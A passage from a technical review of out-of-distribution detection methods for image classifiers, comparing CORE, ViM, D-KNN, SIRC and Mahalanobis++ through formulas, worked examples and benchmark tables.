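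CORE, from Yang and colleagues, ignores the length altogether and scores the direction. It also splits the feature vector differently. ViM separates the principal subspace from everything outside it, whereas CORE separates a single direction, the weights w of the predicted class, from everything perpendicular to it:

x∥ = (x · w / ‖w‖²) w

x⊥ = x − x∥

For each class c, an engineer averages x⊥ over training images of that class and scales the average to length one, which gives a typical direction m꜀. A new image with predicted class c then gets a membership score:

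membership = cos(x⊥, m꜀)

If the predicted class has weights (1, 0, 0), the vector (4, 1, 2) splits into (4, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 2). If the class's typical direction is that of (0, 1, 1), the membership score is 0.95 for (4, 1, 2) and exactly 1 for (4, 2, 2). ViM's residual is 2 for both images in the earlier example because it measures only the third feature.

The final score adds membership to energy after standardising both, meaning that CORE subtracts each score's training average and divides by its standard deviation:

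CORE = (energy − mean energy) / (s.d. of energy) + (membership − mean membership) / (s.d. of membership)

Standardising the scores in CORE sets their weights by how much each score varies, while ViM's α uses the averages. Skipping this step lowered CORE's average AUROC by 2.8 points.

Yang and colleagues tested five networks, each on eight sets of unfamiliar images. The average AUROC figures, in percent, are:

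| Network and training set | Softmax confidence | Energy | Membership alone | ViM | CORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 75.3 | 80.3 | 82.1 |
| WideResNet-40, CIFAR-100 | 74.4 | 77.2 | 76.3 | 78.5 | 80.8 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 78.8 | 82.0 | 84.3 | 82.4 | 86.7 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 79.9 | 79.3 | 82.3 | 77.4 | 84.3 |
| Swin-B, ImageNet | 85.0 | 84.0 | 88.2 | 89.6 | 90.7 |
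| Average | 79.2 | 80.6 | 81.3 | 81.6 | 84.9 |

CORE beat energy, membership and ViM on all five networks. ViM did worse than softmax confidence on ViT-B/16 and barely beat energy on ResNet-50. On ImageNet, every method that needed training images had only about 13 per class. This does not explain ViM's results, because its AUROC rose by less than one point on each of the three networks when it had the full training set.

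CORE did not win everywhere. ComboOOD, which adds Mahalanobis distance to the distance from the nearest training images, reached 87.7% on ResNet-18 and 85.1% on WideResNet-40, but only 71.2% on ViT-B/16. With the full training set, its ViT-B/16 score rose to 83.7%, so much of the shortfall came from having too few images.

### Right angles and independence

Yang and colleagues argue that CORE works because its two parts are perpendicular. They say this makes the failures of energy and membership roughly independent, so one can detect inputs that the other misses. The argument has two weaknesses.

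Perpendicular directions can carry the same information. If a network's feature vectors for three images are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), the axes of the two features are perpendicular, but the value of one feature determines the value of the other. Whether features are independent depends on how their values vary together across images, which the angle between their axes doesn't determine.

Energy also depends on the remainder, not only on the part along the predicted class's weights. In the small network, (4, 1, 1) and (4, 3.9, 1) both have the parallel part (4, 0, 0). The first has logits 4 and 1 and the second has logits 4 and 3.9, so their energies are 4.05 and 4.64. The whole difference comes from the remainder, which CORE uses for membership. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and argue that neural collapse limits it.

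The main evidence on whether the scores fail independently is the correlation between energy and membership, which was 0.30 for a ResNet-18 tested on house numbers and 0.40 for a ResNet-50 tested on ImageNet-O. Some correlation would arise even if the scores were independent within the familiar images and within the unfamiliar ones, because both scores tend to be lower for unfamiliar images. Among familiar images only, the correlation ranged from 0.06 on Swin-B to 0.49 on WideResNet-40. The average correlation among unfamiliar images ranged from 0.05 to 0.30.

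These figures suggest that the two scores are only weakly dependent on most networks, but they do not explain where combining them helps. Yang and colleagues attribute CORE's comparatively low ranking on WideResNet-40 to the high correlation between the scores there. Yet combining them helped most on that network, with a gain of 3.6 points over the better of the two scores, compared with 1.8 to 2.5 points on the other four.

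They also describe the sum as flagging an image if either score is abnormal, which is not quite accurate. An image with standardised scores of −3 and +2 gets a total of −1, while one with −1 and −1 gets −2 and looks less familiar, although neither of its scores is very unusual. A soft minimum of the two scores comes closer to an either-or rule, but it averaged 83.8%, a point below the sum, so adding up weak evidence from both scores seems to help.

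### Separate nearest-neighbour searches

Another method, D-KNN, keeps the parts separate by comparing each one with stored training images. Peng and colleagues developed it from a simpler score, the distance from a feature vector to its k-th nearest training vector. That distance already includes the residual, but the principal part can outweigh it. On a WideResNet-28 trained on CIFAR-10, the principal subspace contained 28 times as much variance as the rest of the feature space. For CIFAR-100, the ratio was 490.

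Suppose a familiar image typically lies 1 unit from its neighbour within the principal subspace and 0.1 outside it. The total distance is √(1² + 0.1²), or 1.005. Doubling the part outside to 0.2 raises the total to only 1.020. But if that part has a standard deviation of 0.02 for familiar images, 0.2 is five standard deviations above the average.

D-KNN scales every feature vector to length one and splits it, relative to the training mean, into a principal and a residual part. It adds the training mean back to each part, scales the result to length one again, and searches for the nearest neighbours of each part separately. The two distances become standardised scores, s for the principal part and t for the residual part, and the final score is a weighted sum:

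D-KNN = βs + (1 − β)t

Higher values mean less familiar images. Peng and colleagues set β to 0.5 in all their main tests.

Their proof that the error rate vanishes as familiar images cluster more tightly assumes that unfamiliar images keep a fixed distance from the cluster. This assumption already provides most of the separation a detector needs. Standardising a single score cannot change how it ranks images, so standardisation helps D-KNN only by giving the residual a larger share of the sum.

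For the WideResNet-28 trained on CIFAR-100, D-KNN raised the average AUROC of nearest-neighbour distance from 91.5% to 93.7%. The most striking change was on handwritten digits, where FPR95 fell from 31.3% to 2.3%. Here D-KNN corrected a weakness of nearest-neighbour distance that the logit-based scores did not share, since softmax confidence already had an FPR95 of 2.8% on these digits and energy had 0.01%.

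Gains on ImageNet were smaller. The table gives AUROC in percent for a ResNet-50, with an average over seven test sets:

| Test set | Softmax confidence | ViM | Nearest neighbour | D-KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 88.3 | 87.1 | 84.9 | 90.8 |
| NINCO | 83.8 | 87.8 | 86.1 | 89.1 |
| Textures | 80.4 | 96.8 | 97.2 | 95.6 |
| ImageNet-O | 29.4 | 70.3 | 84.0 | 79.1 |
| Average of seven | 75.4 | 84.1 | 83.9 | 85.2 |

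Splitting the features made detection worse on Textures and ImageNet-O. With a ResNet-50 trained contrastively, the average AUROC barely changed, from 90.0% to 90.1%.

Peng and colleagues also varied β. Detection was best from 0.4 to 0.6 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.5 to 0.7 on ImageNet, and worse towards either end, which suggests that each part contributes something the other lacks. They describe the ImageNet result as a shift towards the residual, but in their formula a larger β gives more weight to the principal part. Equal weights are within both ranges. Similarly, CORE's average AUROC stayed between 84.1% and 84.9% as the share given to energy went from 0.3 to 0.7.

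### When a sum is worse than one score alone

A simple model shows how good the weaker score must be for a sum to help. Suppose that two standardised scores follow bell curves with the same spread for familiar and unfamiliar images. Let d₁ be the gap between the two groups' averages on the better score, d₂ the gap on the weaker one, and ρ the correlation between the scores within each group. The sum has a gap of d₁ + d₂ and a standard deviation of √(2 + 2ρ). It therefore does worse than the better score alone when

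d₂ < d₁ (√(2 + 2ρ) − 1)

If the scores are uncorrelated, the weaker one needs at least 41% of the better one's gap. When the better score has an AUROC of 90%, the weaker one must therefore reach about 70%. With a correlation of 0.4, it must reach about 81%. A suitable unequal weighting would avoid the loss, but choosing it requires knowing how well each score will work on future unfamiliar images.

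The weaker score can fall short on some kinds of image and not on others. The eight ImageNet test sets in Yang and colleagues' comparison include the four from the original ViM experiments and four more: SSB-hard, NINCO, Places and SUN. Averaging their AUROC figures separately for each group gives these results, in percent:

| Network | Test sets | Energy | ViM | CORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Original four | 84.9 | 90.8 | 93.7 |
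| ResNet-50 | Other four | 79.2 | 74.1 | 79.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | Original four | 81.7 | 85.9 | 88.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | Other four | 76.9 | 68.9 | 80.0 |
| Swin-B | Original four | 87.6 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Swin-B | Other four | 80.5 | 84.6 | 86.7 |

On the original four test sets, ViM beat energy on all three networks, as Wang and colleagues had found on their own networks. On the other four, adding the residual lowered performance by five points on ResNet-50 and eight on ViT-B/16. Swin-B improved on both groups of test sets. The choice of test images therefore explains much of the disagreement over ViM, but the network matters too.

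CORE's losses were smaller, and most were on images that resemble the training data. With ResNet-50, for example, its AUROC on SSB-hard was 67.6%, compared with 70.3% for energy alone. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, it scored 77.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 79.2% for energy. Yang and colleagues say the remainders of such images point in much the same directions as those of familiar ones.

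A combination can have the best average without being the best on any test set. Zöngür and colleagues multiplied two scores instead of adding them. One is the energy from the features with a strong effect on the logits, after a step that amplifies the largest activations. The other is their similarity score for the little-used part of the features. On MobileNetV2, they report these AUROC figures, in percent:

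| Test set | Strong part alone | Little-used part alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 97.67 | 70.43 | 97.43 |
| SUN | 96.24 | 73.12 | 96.02 |
| Places | 93.51 | 64.83 | 93.08 |
| Textures | 92.58 | 96.42 | 94.95 |
| Average | 95.00 | 76.20 | 95.37 |

On each set, one of the parts did better alone than the combination. The combination did better on average because it lost less than half a point on three sets and gained more than two on Textures. Zöngür and colleagues' ResNet-50 results on the same sets follow this pattern, with a larger average gain, from 94.80% to 96.74%. The combination does slightly worse on most images but protects against one bad failure. This tradeoff depends on a weight, which they tuned on images from NINCO. An engineer with no unfamiliar images would have to guess the weight.

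A more basic problem with adding standardised scores is that the sum does not change if a kind of image raises one score by as much as it lowers another. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) criticises simple sums for offering no guarantee against this, but grants that they can be the better test when both scores shift in the same direction. It uses p-values instead, which put different scores on a common scale by measuring how rare each score would be among familiar images.

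There is still a strong case for combining scores when the kinds of images a model will meet are unknown. Novello, Prudent and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods*, compared 28 scores and found that some carried complementary information while others were redundant. Their simplest combination flags an image when at least half of the chosen detectors do. Another estimates the share of familiar images that look at least as familiar as the new image on every score, which lets it account for dependence between the scores. They report clear improvements over single scores, but only some of the 28 were useful in combination.

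Combining more scores does not necessarily make a better detector. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) combines three signals: energy, how close an image is to changing class, and how much its prediction changes after a flip or crop. On ordinary unfamiliar images, it averaged an AUROC of 82.67% over four ImageNet networks, compared with 85.44% for ViM. Gursoy and Mansard designed it mainly for adversarial images, which an attacker alters slightly to mislead the classifier. It had the best average AUROC on these, but on ResNet-50 closeness to changing class worked better alone than all three signals together.

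They also tested weights that change from image to image. Giving more weight to whichever signal was most unusual helped with adversarial images. But on ordinary unfamiliar images, equal weights gave the best overall result of the versions they compared.

### Keeping the ability to spot mistakes

People often want a detector to reject predictions that are likely to be wrong. Rejecting a familiar image then does no harm if the classifier would have mislabelled it. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, argue that many detectors improve their benchmark results while becoming worse at this task. On a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes, energy separated iNaturalist's plant images from familiar images better than softmax confidence did, because it gave misclassified familiar images scores closer to those of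 correctly classified ones. It was no better than softmax confidence at separating the plants from the correctly classified images.

A sum such as ViM has a similar cost. The residual has little to do with whether a familiar image gets the right label, but every small difference in it shifts the ranking. Xia and Bouganis proposed a combination, SIRC, in which the feature score matters only when it is abnormal:

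SIRC = −(1 − c) × (1 + exp(−(S − a) / σ))

Here c is softmax confidence, and S is either the L1 feature norm or the residual with its sign reversed, so a lower S means a less familiar image. σ is the standard deviation of S among familiar images, and a is three standard deviations below their mean S. For images with an average S, the last factor is 1.05, so SIRC ranks them exactly as confidence does. Six standard deviations below the mean, the factor is 21. An image with a confidence of 0.95 therefore scores about −0.05 at the mean S and −1.05 at six standard deviations below it.

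Xia and Bouganis report that SIRC matched or beat softmax confidence at separating correct predictions from everything else, across a range of convolutional networks and unfamiliar images. But its formula can miss unfamiliar images that have very high confidence. An image with a confidence of 0.9999 and the same extreme S scores −0.002, so it still ranks as safer than an ordinary image with a confidence of 0.95. ViM could flag that image, because a large enough residual can outweigh any energy.

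## Dividing out the feature length before measuring distance

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's feature vector lies from the nearest class mean, relative to how much familiar features usually vary in each direction. Like the residual, it usually depends on the vector's length as well as its direction, and on many networks length has so much influence that the score works badly. Müller and Hein found that dividing every feature vector by its length before measuring distance lowered the average FPR95 on 44 ImageNet networks from 42.5% to 34.9%, the best result of the 16 scores they compared.

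### The formula and its two assumptions

Lee and colleagues proposed the score in 2018. An engineer computes the mean feature vector μ꜀ of each class, and one covariance matrix Σ that describes how training features vary around their own class means. The squared distance from a new image to class c is

d꜀(x) = (x − μ꜀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ꜀)

The score is the smallest of these distances, and a higher value means a less familiar image.

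The formula assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional version of a bell curve, and that all classes have the same covariance, so their clusters differ in position but not in size or shape. Sharing one matrix helps in practice because a covariance matrix for 2,048 features has about two million distinct entries, and ImageNet has only about 1,300 training images per class, too few to estimate a separate matrix for each.

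Along the principal directions of Σ, the distance is a simple sum:

d꜀(x) = Σᵢ yᵢ² / λᵢ

Here yᵢ is the deviation from the class mean along direction i, and λᵢ is the variance of familiar features in that direction. Deviations therefore count heavily in directions where familiar features hardly vary.

Most of these low-variance directions lie outside the principal subspace, so the Mahalanobis distance behaves partly like a residual score.

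### Where the distance gets its information

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, measured how much the low-variance directions contribute by computing the distance from only some of the 512 principal components of a ResNet's features. They used a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the unfamiliar images.

| Components used | AUROC (%) |
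|---|---|
| All 512 | 93.92 |
| The first 9 | 88.09 |
| The other 503 | 94.05 |

The first nine components held about 70% of the variance, but neither leaving them out nor ignoring the classes hurt detection. When Kamoi and Kobayashi measured the distance from the mean of all training images, the AUROC was again 93.92%, and it was 93.94% without the first nine components. The remaining components were enough for detection, although a classifier that used only them labelled just 20.5% of images correctly, compared with 94.1% for one that used only the first nine.

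Lee and colleagues derived the distance as a form of classification confidence. Kamoi and Kobayashi concluded that it mostly uses different information from confidence and should therefore combine well with it. They tested this on a DenseNet, another convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-100. On small ImageNet photographs that they had not used for tuning, a version of the distance that ignores classes had an AUROC of 74.1%, and ODIN, a refined form of softmax confidence, had 68.2%. Combining the two scores gave 86.3%.

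House numbers look very different from CIFAR-10 images. The low-variance directions are less useful when the unfamiliar images are similar to the training data. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-100 and tested it on CIFAR-10. Only the 120 directions with the most variance separated the two datasets. The others contributed about equally to the distances of familiar and unfamiliar images, and there were so many of them that they obscured the difference. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of about 75%, compared with 80% for softmax confidence.

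Their remedy, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all training images regardless of class. In a direction where all classes have the same mean, the two distances nearly cancel. The subtraction raised the AUROC to 81%. On a vision transformer with extensive pretraining, the ordinary distance already reached 94.42%, and the relative version did slightly worse, at 93.09%.

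The directions that matter also depend on the network. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) recomputed the distance on ImageNet transformers using only the highest-variance or only the lowest-variance directions. A ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K did best mainly with low-variance directions. Some other networks came close to their best result with only a few high-variance directions, and others needed most of the directions.

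*MaRS* uses an autoencoder, a small network that compresses feature vectors and tries to rebuild them, and computes a Mahalanobis distance on its residual alone. Over five tests on microscope, X-ray and skin images, this scaled residual had an average AUROC of 86.01%, compared with 81.56% for the residual's plain length.

### Why short vectors look familiar

Müller and Hein set out to explain why a more accurate classifier can be worse at detecting unknown objects. A SwinV2-B transformer classified 87.1% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 84.5% for a ViT-B/16. But with the Mahalanobis distance, the SwinV2-B's FPR95 on the unknown objects in NINCO was 58.2%, compared with 31.3% for the ViT.

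Müller and Hein checked the two assumptions and found that SwinV2-B violates both. If its features were Gaussian, the vectors within a class would have nearly equal lengths, because small random variations in 1,024 dimensions average out. For independent entries with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the length is about 32, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. Features they drew from the fitted Gaussians varied little in length, but the real training features varied far more, both within classes and between them.

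The classes also differed in spread. In a given direction, a single class's variance typically differed from the shared variance by about half in SwinV2-B, but by only about a fifth in the ViT.

Length then largely determined the score. In SwinV2-B, images with longer feature vectors had larger Mahalanobis distances, whether or not the images were in-distribution. Many NINCO images had fairly short vectors in this network, so the detector accepted them.

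To test whether length was the cause, Müller and Hein multiplied the feature vectors of the NINCO images by a constant, which changes their length but not their direction, and left the ImageNet vectors unchanged. The detector accepted none of the NINCO images at twice their original length and all of them at about half. It still accepted all of them when the constant was zero, which turns every NINCO image into the same vector of zeros.

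A vector of zeros can score as familiar, as an idealised example shows. Suppose a class has 1,024 features, each with a variance of 1, and a mean vector of length 20. The squared distance of the class's own images from the mean averages 1,024, because each feature adds about 1. The zero vector's squared distance is only 20², or 400, so it scores as more familiar than nearly every real member of the class. Almost all points in a high-dimensional Gaussian lie far from the centre, but a score that treats closer points as more familiar cannot flag a point for being too close.

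The same example reproduces the scaling experiment. The images in this class have a typical squared length of 1,424, which is 400 from the mean and 1,024 from the variation around it. Take an unfamiliar vector of the same length, at right angles to the class mean:

| Length of the unfamiliar vector | Squared distance from the class mean |
|---|---|
| Half | 400 + 356 = 756 |
| Unchanged | 400 + 1,424 = 1,824 |
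| Double | 400 + 5,696 = 6,096 |

A threshold of about 1,100 would accept 95% of the class. The detector would then flag the original vector and the doubled one but accept the halved one, even though all three point in the same direction.

Unfamiliar photographs often have longer vectors than familiar ones, which helps the Mahalanobis distance detect them. But a detector that depends on this will miss any unfamiliar image with a short vector. The feature norm has the opposite weakness, since it treats short vectors as unfamiliar and misses unfamiliar images with long ones.

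### Normalising before fitting

The repair that Müller and Hein propose, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its L2 norm:

x̂ = x / ‖x‖₂

An engineer divides each training feature vector by its length before computing the class means and the covariance matrix, then does the same to the feature vector of each new image. The network needs no retraining. Multiplying a feature vector by a positive constant no longer changes its score, so the scaling experiment would have no effect unless it multiplied the features by zero.

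In most of the networks that Müller and Hein examined, normalised vectors were closer to Gaussian than the original vectors, although they cannot be exactly Gaussian because they all lie on a sphere. In SwinV2-B, the typical difference between class variance and shared variance fell from about half to about a third. The familiar images that the detector wrongly flagged came from 728 classes instead of 634, which suggests that it was less biased against particular classes. FPR95 on NINCO fell from 58.2% to 31.3%.

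### Noise images

Bitterwolf and colleagues, who assembled NINCO, also made 17 sets of artificial images, such as plain colours and noise, which they called unit tests. Any useful detector should pass these tests, but detectors based on the Mahalanobis distance often failed them.

The short feature vectors of such images offer an explanation, because they tend to make the Mahalanobis distance small. Müller and Hein counted a test as failed if the FPR95 was at least 10%. Normalisation removed every failure on three networks that they highlight:

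| Network | Failures out of 17, Mahalanobis | Failures out of 17, Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 5 | 0 |
| SwinV2-B | 10 | 0 |
| ViT-B/16 with CLIP pretraining | 14 | 0 |

CLIP pretraining teaches a network to match images with their captions. All three networks had extra pretraining on large image collections, and their results are better than most. Across the 39 networks for which Müller and Hein list results, normalisation cut the average number of failures from 9.1 to 3.3, but 20 networks still failed at least one test. A ConvNeXt-B trained only on ImageNet failed 16 tests before normalisation and 15 after. Length cannot explain those 15 failures, so many of the noise images must have feature vectors that point in familiar directions.

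The failures also depend on small details of training. Müller and Hein (2024) found in *How to Train Your ViT for OOD Detection* that ViT-B/16 networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K mostly had an FPR95 near zero on the noise images when fine-tuned with a learning rate of 0.01, but never below 30% with a rate of 0.03.

### Results on 44 ImageNet networks

Müller and Hein used 44 publicly available ImageNet networks and the five test sets of the OpenOOD benchmark for their main comparison. The table gives percentages averaged over the 44 networks.

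| Score | FPR95, all five sets | FPR95, near | FPR95, far | AUROC, all five sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 52.7 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 85.0 |
| Maximum logit | 49.0 | 62.0 | 40.4 | 84.4 |
| ViM | 41.9 | 62.7 | 28.1 | 89.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5 | 62.5 | 29.1 | 89.1 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8 | 58.8 | 30.5 | 89.8 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9 | 52.9 | 23.0 | 91.2 |

ViM and the ordinary Mahalanobis distance beat maximum logit overall only because they did better on the far-OOD sets. On near-OOD images, both were slightly worse. Mahalanobis++ was better than maximum logit by about nine points on near-OOD images and 17 points on far-OOD images, but it still accepted more than half of the near-OOD images.

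Normalisation improved the Mahalanobis distance on 41 of the 44 networks, and Mahalanobis++ was the best of all the scores on 30. The gain was 2.1 points in AUROC and 7.6 points in FPR95.

ViM beat softmax confidence on 41 networks but did worse than maximum logit on seven. The table lists the FPR95 for every network on which ViM lost to either score. "In21k" means the network was pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

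| Network | Softmax confidence | Maximum logit | ViM | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50-supcon | 54.0 | 48.4 | 72.0 | 95.5 | 44.5 |
| ViT-S16-augreg | 64.8 | 60.0 | 68.1 | 49.3 | 49.2 |
| Mixer-B16-In21k | 71.5 | 75.0 | 71.8 | 63.3 | 52.5 |
| ViT-B16-augreg | 64.3 | 60.1 | 63.4 | 49.6 | 48.0 |
| ViT-B16-In21k-augreg2 | 55.3 | 47.5 | 53.9 | 54.2 | 38.2 |
| SwinV2-L-In21k | 40.4 | 34.5 | 39.0 | 41.8 | 24.7 |
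| SwinV2-B-In21k | 43.4 | 35.3 | 35.7 | 41.6 | 26.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2-L-In21k | 35.0 | 28.5 | 28.7 | 27.8 | 18.8 |

ViM did worse than softmax confidence on the first three networks, though the gap on Mixer was only 0.3 points. It also did worse than maximum logit on SwinV2-B and ConvNeXtV2-L, by margins just as small.

Uneven feature lengths may explain some of these losses, because ViM does not normalise features either. They probably do not explain the losses on ViT-S16-augreg and ViT-B16-augreg, where normalisation hardly changed the Mahalanobis distance's performance and even the unnormalised distance performed far better than ViM.

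### CIFAR networks and a separate test

Müller and Hein also tested eight CIFAR-100 networks, three of them convolutional networks from the ResNet family and the other five pretrained on ImageNet or ImageNet-21K. The table gives FPR95 in percent, averaged over six sets of unfamiliar images.

| Network | Softmax confidence | Maximum logit | ViM | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
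| ResNet-18 | 80.59 | 79.87 | 79.61 | 79.48 | 72.92 |
| ResNet-34 | 76.93 | 75.33 | 77.17 | 76.63 | 74.51 |
| ResNeXt-29 | 82.31 | 82.30 | 76.40 | 77.67 | 67.71 |
| Five pretrained networks | 51.40 | 41.94 | 35.45 | 37.27 | 27.59 |

ViM and softmax confidence were within a point of each other on ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, but ViM was 16 points better on the pretrained networks. The pretrained results call for some caution because Tiny ImageNet, one of the six sets, consists of ImageNet photographs, and those networks may have been pretrained on some of the images meant to be unfamiliar.

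In a separate comparison, *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) reports an average FPR95 on three ImageNet networks (ResNet-50, Swin-B and ViT-B) of 66.41% for softmax confidence, 62.86% for Mahalanobis, 54.67% for ViM and 47.42% for Mahalanobis++. On a CIFAR-100 ResNet-18, Mahalanobis had an FPR95 of 90.68%, almost 11 points worse than softmax confidence, and Mahalanobis++ had 70.33%.

Mahalanobis++ was not the best method in every test. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, its FPR95 (49.64%) was only slightly better than that of softmax confidence (51.34%) and much worse than that of the energy score (39.78%). ViM had the worst FPR95 of the four, at 57.48%. Mahalanobis++ had a slightly higher AUROC than the energy score.

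Kim and Yoon's own score adds information about the other classes. A familiar image tends to be close to one class mean and far from all the rest, so its distances vary a lot. With four classes, its squared distances might be 1, 9, 9 and 9, which have a variance of 12. An unfamiliar image might have distances of 5, 7, 7 and 9, with a variance of only 2. MahaVar multiplies this variance by a small constant and counts it as evidence that the image is familiar:

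MahaVar = −min꜀ d꜀(x̂) + α Var꜀(d꜀(x̂))

A higher value means a more familiar image. MahaVar lowered the average FPR95 on the three ImageNet networks from 47.42% to 44.74%. The variance alone was a poor score, with an AUROC of 59.91%. Kim and Yoon chose α using a validation set that included unfamiliar images, which an engineer may not have.

### Networks that normalisation does not help

Mahalanobis++ did worse than the ordinary Mahalanobis distance on three networks. Two of them are vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21K and trained with augreg, a carefully tuned mix of image augmentation and regularisation. FPR95 rose from 25.7% to 28.3% on the base-sized network and from 21.0% to 23.9% on the large one.

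Müller and Hein found that these networks already satisfy the Gaussian assumptions fairly well. Their feature lengths vary little and have no visible correlation with the Mahalanobis distance, and the classes have similar covariances. Normalisation therefore has little to correct, and it may discard a little useful information. Smaller augreg networks with the same pretraining did benefit, so the recipe's name doesn't reliably predict whether normalisation will help. FPR95 fell from 36.7% to 31.7% on the small network and from 55.5% to 48.0% on the tiny one.

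Augreg2, the differently fine-tuned version of the base-sized augreg network, has much more uneven feature lengths. Its FPR95 was 28.5 points worse than augreg's without normalisation, but only 9.9 points worse with normalisation. Uneven lengths therefore seem to account for much of the difference, but not all of it.

The third exception is a standard ResNet-50, where the average FPR95 rose from 49.5% to 52.0%. Normalisation lowered FPR95 on near-OOD images from 75.5% to 65.4%, but raised it on far-OOD images from 32.2% to 43.0%. In this network, feature length seems to have hurt detection of images that resemble the training data and helped with those that do not.

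ResNet50-supcon, which was trained contrastively, is the opposite extreme. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance accepted 95.5% of unfamiliar images, slightly more than random guessing would, while Mahalanobis++ accepted 44.5%. Contrastive training usually compares feature vectors after normalising them, so the loss does not directly control their original length. Haas and colleagues found that when a network normalises features during training, unfamiliar images tend to have shorter vectors. If that also happened here, vector length would have been a useful score by itself, but the Mahalanobis distance would have wrongly scored short vectors as familiar.

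Feature length can therefore help detection in one network and confound it in another. Even where length is informative, it makes detection worse if the score uses it with the wrong sign.

### Removing only part of the length

Janiak and colleagues treat normalisation as a matter of degree. They divide each feature vector by a power of its length:

x / ‖x‖^β

Setting β = 0 leaves the features unchanged, and β = 1 gives Mahalanobis++. Values in between shrink the differences in length without removing them. For example, β = 0.5 turns vectors of length 4 and 16 into vectors of length 2 and 4. A negative β exaggerates the differences, and a β above 1 reverses the order of the lengths.

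The best value of β varied widely between networks and test sets, and was sometimes negative. Full normalisation raised FPR95 from 35.7% to 38.7% on a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K, but lowered it from 33.5% to 27.8% on a network with CLIP pretraining. Janiak and colleagues also measured how much the logarithm of the distance varied among familiar images. As β increased, this variation grew in a ViT but shrank in a CLIP network, which may partly explain why normalisation helps one and not the other.

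They choose β without using any unfamiliar images. For each candidate value, they measure how many directions the training features vary in locally and how steeply the variance within classes falls from one principal direction to the next. They multiply the two numbers and pick the β where the product has its most pronounced peak or dip.

The average FPR95 over 12 transformers was 37.2% without normalisation, 36.0% with full normalisation and 35.3% with the chosen β, compared with 52.7% for softmax confidence. The gain from normalisation is much smaller than Müller and Hein's 7.6 points, partly because the ordinary distance already worked well on most of these networks. Choosing β lowers FPR95 by less than one further point on average, so full normalisation is a reasonable default unless the network's feature lengths are nearly constant.

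## Which unfamiliar inputs each score misses

Mahalanobis++ probably accepted some of the near-OOD images correctly, because the standard test sets include many photographs of ImageNet objects. Every score can miss an unknown animal that closely resembles a known one. Softmax confidence also misses unfamiliar images when the classifier happens to assign a high probability to one class. Feature scores tend to reject familiar objects shown in an unusual style.

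### Familiar objects in the test sets

Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random images from each common test set for objects from the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The table gives the share of images in which they found one, leaving out unclear cases.

| Test set | Images showing an ImageNet object (%) |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5 |
| Species (photographs of living things) | 57.0 |
| SSB-hard | 41.6 |
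| Textures | 25.6 |
| Textures without the four overlapping patterns | 20.0 |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9 |
| iNaturalist | 2.5 |

Sometimes a whole category overlapped with an ImageNet class, as the hayfield category in Places does with hay. In other images, an object from an ImageNet class appeared by accident, such as a plate next to a table knife.

Contamination on this scale makes good detectors look bad. If 57% of a test set shows familiar objects, even a perfect detector that accepts 95% of familiar images has an FPR95 of about 54%. Removing the contaminated images from Species lowered a vision transformer's FPR95 by 25.6 points with softmax confidence and by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis distance. On Places, the reductions were 19.6 and 26.3 points. For this network, at least, contamination had made the feature score's advantage look smaller than it was.

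To build NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues first chose categories that no ImageNet class covers, checking dictionary definitions and biological taxonomy. They then looked at every photograph and removed doubtful cases and any that showed even part of an ImageNet object. Because 1,000 classes are hard to remember, they displayed a vision transformer's top five predictions beside each image. The predictions may have made them more likely to notice objects that the network recognises than objects it misses.

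For a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K, ViM was the best score on the older sets, but Mahalanobis was the best on NINCO, and relative Mahalanobis rose from sixth place to second. Cleaning may not fully explain these changes, because NINCO also contains different categories. On NINCO, ViM had a lower average FPR95 than softmax confidence for 17 of 26 ImageNet classifiers, and relative Mahalanobis did for 22.

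### Unknown objects that resemble known ones

The best detector in that study, a ViT with the Mahalanobis distance, accepted 27.5% of unfamiliar images on average over NINCO's 64 categories. But it accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, 91% of the cat-faced spiders and 84% of the doughnuts. The classifiers often misclassified these as sea lions, barn spiders and bagels.

A doughnut has most of the patterns that identify a bagel, so a classifier trained on bagels but not doughnuts can give it a feature vector close to those of bagels and inside the principal subspace. That vector then has an ordinary norm, a small residual, a nearby class mean and a high "bagel" logit, so a detector using any score computed from it will accept the image.

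The photographs contain enough information to tell the fur seals apart. A ViT trained on ImageNet-21K, which includes fur seals as a category, labelled 92% of them correctly. The detector's ViT had also learned the ImageNet-21K categories before its final training on ImageNet. Either that training removed the distinction from the features, or it survived and the Mahalanobis distance gave it too little weight.

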